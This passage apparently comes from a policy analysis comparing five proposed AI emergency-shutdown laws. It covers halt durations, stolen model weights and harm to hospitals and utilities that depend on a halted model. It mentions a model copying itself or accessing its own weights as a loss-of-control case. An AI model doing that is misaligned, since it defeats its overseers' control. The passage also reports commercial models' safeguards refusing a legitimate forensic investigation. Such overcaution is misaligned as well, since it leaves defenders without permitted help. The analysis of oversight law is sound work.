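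Under **RAAIA**, the halt could last 62 days before the President had to agree to it, or 184 days on Chilson's account. The President appointed the Administrator, so is hardly an outsider. Congress might not have to approve the halt until 21 September 2027, or 21 January 2028 on Chilson's account.

**ARI's blueprint** would allow 17 days if the court had two weeks to rule, provided that Congress banned repeat orders.

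**The FRONTIER Act** sets no maximum length for a halt. A provisional order could last until 4 September and a final order until 3 December, after which the Secretary could keep renewing the final order unless OpenAI won in court.

**The AI Kill Switch Act and ControlAI's amendment** have no maximum either. Under the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI would have until 19 September to petition the appeals court. The amendment would require the minister to report to Parliament by 28 July, but Parliament usually begins its summer break around then, so a debate might have to wait until September.

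RAAIA, whose powers Chilson called "dictatorial", is therefore one of only two texts that would require someone other than the official to approve a long halt. Under the others, the halt could continue until the official lifted it or the company won in court.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would face a difficult choice about whether to request a hearing. If it requested one on 21 July, the Secretary would have until 20 August to decide, and the provisional order would lapse a week after the decision unless a final order replaced it. If OpenAI did not request one, the Secretary could issue a final order as early as 1 August, and OpenAI could then go to court. Skipping the hearing might therefore get OpenAI into court sooner, but the Secretary could also wait until 4 September, and OpenAI would have no hearing or court review in the meantime.

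OpenAI's response suggests how long a justified halt might need to last. On 26 August, 36 days after its disclosure, the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. A 72-hour order would have expired long before OpenAI thought it safe to continue, so under ARI's plan the government would have needed the court's help. The Kill Switch Act might not have covered that training, because its list of actions deals with running a model and giving people access to it. The list is not exhaustive, but OpenAI could argue that a pause in training goes beyond what Congress intended.

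### If someone has already copied the weights

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and has not reported losing a copy. Suppose instead that a criminal group had copied them before 21 July and was running the model on rented machines.

RAAIA provides for this best. Once the President had declared an emergency, the government could seize the copies it found within the United States and cut off the hardware running them.

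ControlAI's amendment would also help, since it does not depend on the developer. But the copy would have to be in Britain, officials would have to find it, and the minister would need evidence that it had compromised a protected network. A court might doubt that a model available only to criminals was "used or deployed" as the amendment requires.

ARI's emergency power covers only developers' activities. A thief who has never trained a frontier model is not a covered developer, so the official could order OpenAI to stop, but the stolen copy would keep running.

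The FRONTIER Act makes the theft of weights a reportable incident, which would at least give the government a warning. If the thief were a rival frontier developer, the Secretary could issue a separate order against that company, but the Secretary's orders would not reach a criminal group with no ties to OpenAI.

That bill also leaves a gap in the Secretary's powers before any theft occurs. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, but the Secretary may restrict only the model's development, deployment or internal use. If OpenAI had left dangerous weights on a badly protected server, the Secretary could not directly order OpenAI to move them. The nearest remedy would be to forbid OpenAI from using the model until it improved its security.

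The Kill Switch Act does little about thieves. A shutdown order can go only to a covered company, and that would not include criminals who do not sell access on a large scale. The Secretary could still investigate abroad where the law allowed. The Secretary could also act against OpenAI if the model had copied itself, because the Act's examples of lost control include a model that gains access to its own weights without permission.

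### If hospitals or utilities depend on the model

Halting the research model would have inconvenienced almost nobody outside OpenAI. But suppose the order covers GPT-5.6 Sol, and that hospitals use it to sort urgent referrals and an electricity company uses it to schedule repairs.

Of the five texts, only the Kill Switch Act expressly addresses this danger, through its provisions on critical infrastructure, backup systems and warnings to users.

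But these protections are weaker in an emergency than they look. The duty to consider infrastructure applies to writing the rules, and the bill does not repeat it for emergency orders. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, not to the harm the shutdown would do. A hospital might also receive its warning after the model had gone offline.

The FRONTIER Act does not mention hospitals, but it allows partial orders, so the Secretary could suspend the model for the general public and let named hospitals keep using it under supervision. Every order must include a timetable for compliance, which could give the electricity company a few days to switch to an alternative. The Secretary would not have to offer either concession.

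An official under RAAIA or ARI's plan could also choose extra safeguards instead of a full halt, though neither text, as published, requires the official to consider the people who depend on a model. ControlAI's amendment would make operators practise for a shutdown, but it does not require the minister to weigh the harm to a hospital whose records are in the same building.

A broad halt could also hamper the response to an attack. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own machines. An order that stopped everyone from using frontier models might have prevented it from using that model too, if the model was large enough to be covered.

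Hospitals and utilities could partly protect themselves. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* suggests that a business keep a second system that can switch to another model immediately. That would work if the government halted only OpenAI's model. Under a general moratorium, which RAAIA allows, the backup might go offline at the same time unless the Administrator had exempted it.
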